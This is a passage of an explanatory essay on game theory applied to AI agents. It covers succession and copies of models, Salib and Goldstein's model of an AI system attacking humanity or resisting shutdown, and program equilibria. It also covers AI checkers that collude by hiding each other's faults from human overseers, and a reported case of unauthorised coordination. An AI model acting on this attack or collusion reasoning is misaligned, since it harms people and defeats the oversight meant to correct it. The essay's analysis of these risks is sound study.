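A model about to retire would defect in its last round anyway, so the rules use that round to reward earlier cooperation. If the model defects one round early, it gains 1 in that round, but its last payoff falls from 3 to 1. In the older model's last round, the younger model accepts 0 instead of 1 because its remaining ten rounds are worth 21 if it complies and 10 if it doesn't. Each model averages 1.95 per round over its whole service.

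Newcomers need the record of past play, since they may have to punish a partner for something it did before they arrived. They don't have to be held responsible for a predecessor's violations.

A model's successors may also inherit its stakes. In *A “Super” Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006), each short-lived player has the same preferences as an infinitely lived one, so replacement does not lower δ. Newcomers learn about the past only through private messages from their predecessors. Under mild conditions, patient players can then sustain even payoffs below the minmax, which is impossible when everyone sees the full history. Private notes from a retired model therefore cannot replace a shared record.

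Whether an AI system has a stake in its successor's payoffs depends partly on why its owner replaces it. New pricing software usually serves the same firm as the old. But if a developer replaces a model because it had the wrong goals, the successor should value different things.

### Memory, copies and logs

A language model that keeps no memory between conversations can punish a defector only if someone supplies a record of past play, as the prompts in *CoopEval* did for the last three rounds. Whoever keeps that record can alter it. The record must also identify the player, and an agent that can change its name freely can escape punishment for past defections, which is known as the problem of cheap pseudonyms.

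Copies raise the opposite problem, because many agents may count as one player. Collective punishment deters isolated defections more easily than joint ones. Suppose ten copies of a model share their payoffs, and each plays the running game with a different partner. If any copy defects, all ten partners defect forever. A single defection then gains the copies 1 and loses them 10 in every later round, so a δ of 1/11 is enough to deter it. If all ten copies defect at once, they gain 10 and lose 10 per round, so the threshold is 1/2 again. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker.

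Perfect monitoring would require complete, reliable logs that all players can read. In practice, the operator usually holds an agent's logs, and other agents see only its messages and their results. If both players in the running game learn of a defection only through an audit that catches one defection in ten and never raises a false alarm, grim trigger sustains cooperation only when δ is at least about 0.91, instead of 0.5.

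Copies of one model may also misread evidence in the same way. When signals are private, these shared errors can help them cooperate, as in the earlier example with grim trigger.

A human overseer can use the logs to expose a cartel of agents, but if the agents can read the logs too, they can use them to catch and punish members who leave the cartel.

### When an attack ends the game

Every folk theorem relies on the other players being there to respond after a defection. Salib and Goldstein study a case in which the other player may not be. They model humanity as one player and AI systems of roughly human ability but different goals as the other.

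Humans and the AI system can each attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by humans includes shutting the system down or retraining it. The payoffs are Axelrod's multiplied by 1,000. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. A successful attack permanently removes the other side, which then cannot retaliate as tit-for-tat requires. A treaty against attacks would not help either, because no court could enforce it after a successful attack.

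Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then trade, for example by exchanging computing power for a new vaccine. Each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. Courts deter breaches of contract, so the players don't need to punish breaches by defecting. A side that attacks gives up all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has received a total of 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking.

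This calculation ignores discounting, which Salib and Goldstein expect would generally just increase the number of trades required. But an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ) today, which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At δ = 0.9995, peace becomes worth more than an attack after about 3,600 trades. At δ = 0.999, the whole series is worth 3,000, so peace never becomes worth more. The payoffs are only illustrative, but any fixed prize for attacking implies a similar threshold for δ.

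The model's treatment of that prize also favours peace. An attacker ends up with 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, so a late attack forfeits everything it has earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, only the loss of future trade would deter it. The winner might also invest what it captures. At a return of 0.1% per round, 5,000 yields 5 every round, compared with 3 from trade, so attacking would be better however patient the player is.

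Peace then depends on whether trade is worth more than the resources that could be captured. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could be worth more, even if AI systems became better than humans at every task, because human labour would free the AI systems for more valuable work. They concede that trade might be worth less if, for instance, energy were scarce and humans needed too much of it to survive.

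Even when peace is worth more, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this but argue that risk dominance favours trade. With their payoffs, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to attack or trade expects 3,000 from attacking, so trade must be worth at least 6,000, rather than 5,000, to be risk-dominant. Their appendix gives a three-round example in which trade is worth 12 to each side, a lone attack 10 and a mutual attack 2. They call trade the only risk-dominant equilibrium, but by the same test it ties with attack. They also suggest granting the rights while AI systems are still weak, as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

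Payoffs may also change as AI systems become more capable. Suppose both sides know that from some date on, an AI system will do better by attacking. Humans would then do better to attack just before that date, the AI system just before that, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein use this kind of argument against a right not to be deleted, a weaker proposal than contract rights. They expect that contract rights would at worst delay a conflict, but if both sides knew the date, the conflict would not be delayed. Uncertainty about the date could make delay possible.

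The folk theorems assume that each side can still hurt the other in later rounds. Two proposals aim to keep this true of humans and AI systems. The law could forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and could require them to log how they use computing power. Humans could also develop ways to deter an attack, such as an off switch that works only some of the time or a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips.

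### Agents that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that players can cooperate even in a game played only once if they submit programs that read each other's code before acting. He called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

The simplest such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players in the running game submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because it defects.

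Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for these games. Players can sustain even the lopsided payoffs (1.1, 2.45) without valuing the future at all. Player 1's program always cooperates and player 2's defects with probability 45%, as long as each finds that the other player submitted the agreed program. A program that finds anything else defects. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, so the players again have to select one equilibrium from many.

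Programs that compare code are also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect. Independently built agents would need a test based on behaviour.

One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If there is a proof of P, both programs find it and cooperate, so P is true. The proof system can prove this conditional from the code alone. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. Andrew Critch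 and co-authors showed in 2022 that this also works when the programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

In another approach, the program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in turn until one cooperates outright, which takes 20 runs on average at ε = 5%. This resembles generous tit-for-tat, with a simulated move in place of the other player's last move. In the running example, defecting gains 1 but loses 2(1 − ε), so it brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/2.

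*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that this method cannot sustain every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, even with two players. The paper also shows that with three players, each program has to simulate two others, so each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average and the process may never finish.

Real agents rarely have full access to each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation possible in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread.

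It is unclear how far this applies to language models. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and another agent cannot prove how the model will act by reading them. The owner could also switch to a different model after the inspection.

### Copies that choose alike

Two copies of a model may cooperate without reading each other's code and without the threat of punishment. If they always make the same choice, the only possible payoffs in the running game are (2, 2) when both cooperate and (1, 1) when both defect, so each copy does better by cooperating.

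Suppose instead that their choices match with probability p, whichever action a copy takes. A copy that cooperates expects 2p, and one that defects expects 3 − 2p, so cooperating looks better if p is above 3/4. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a reason to cooperate. A copy's choice is evidence about what the other will do but does not cause it, and whatever the other does, defecting gains 1. Nash equilibrium is based on this causal reasoning, so in equilibrium both copies defect.

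A developer who chooses one policy for all copies avoids this dispute, because that choice does determine what both copies do. But copies may receive different instructions, which lowers p, and a policy of always cooperating lets other models exploit them. A model could instead cooperate only with agents similar to itself. Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors studied this kind of rule in 2023, using programs that receive a single measure of how similar they are.

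### Cooperation at whose expense?

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023), by Vincent Conitzer and Caspar Oesterheld, sets out a research agenda for a game theory of advanced AI agents. Conitzer and Oesterheld want to help such agents avoid disastrous interactions, and they see some differences between the agents and people as opportunities for cooperation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and co-authors, gives more attention to harmful cooperation. It distinguishes collusion from two failures to cooperate: miscoordination between agents with the same goals and conflict between agents with different goals.

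The two positions are compatible, because cooperation that benefits the agents can help people outside the game or, as with pricing algorithms, harm them.

Duclaux and colleagues consider AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work. If each system gains by reporting the other's faults but both are better off when neither reports, they face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation means staying silent. Their human overseers want both to defect by reporting faults. AI agents have already coordinated without authorisation, according to an August 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

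Developers can make such collusion harder by changing the agents' partners often, clearing their memories, and hiding each agent's logs and code from the others. These measures would also make it harder for agents working for different people to keep their agreements.
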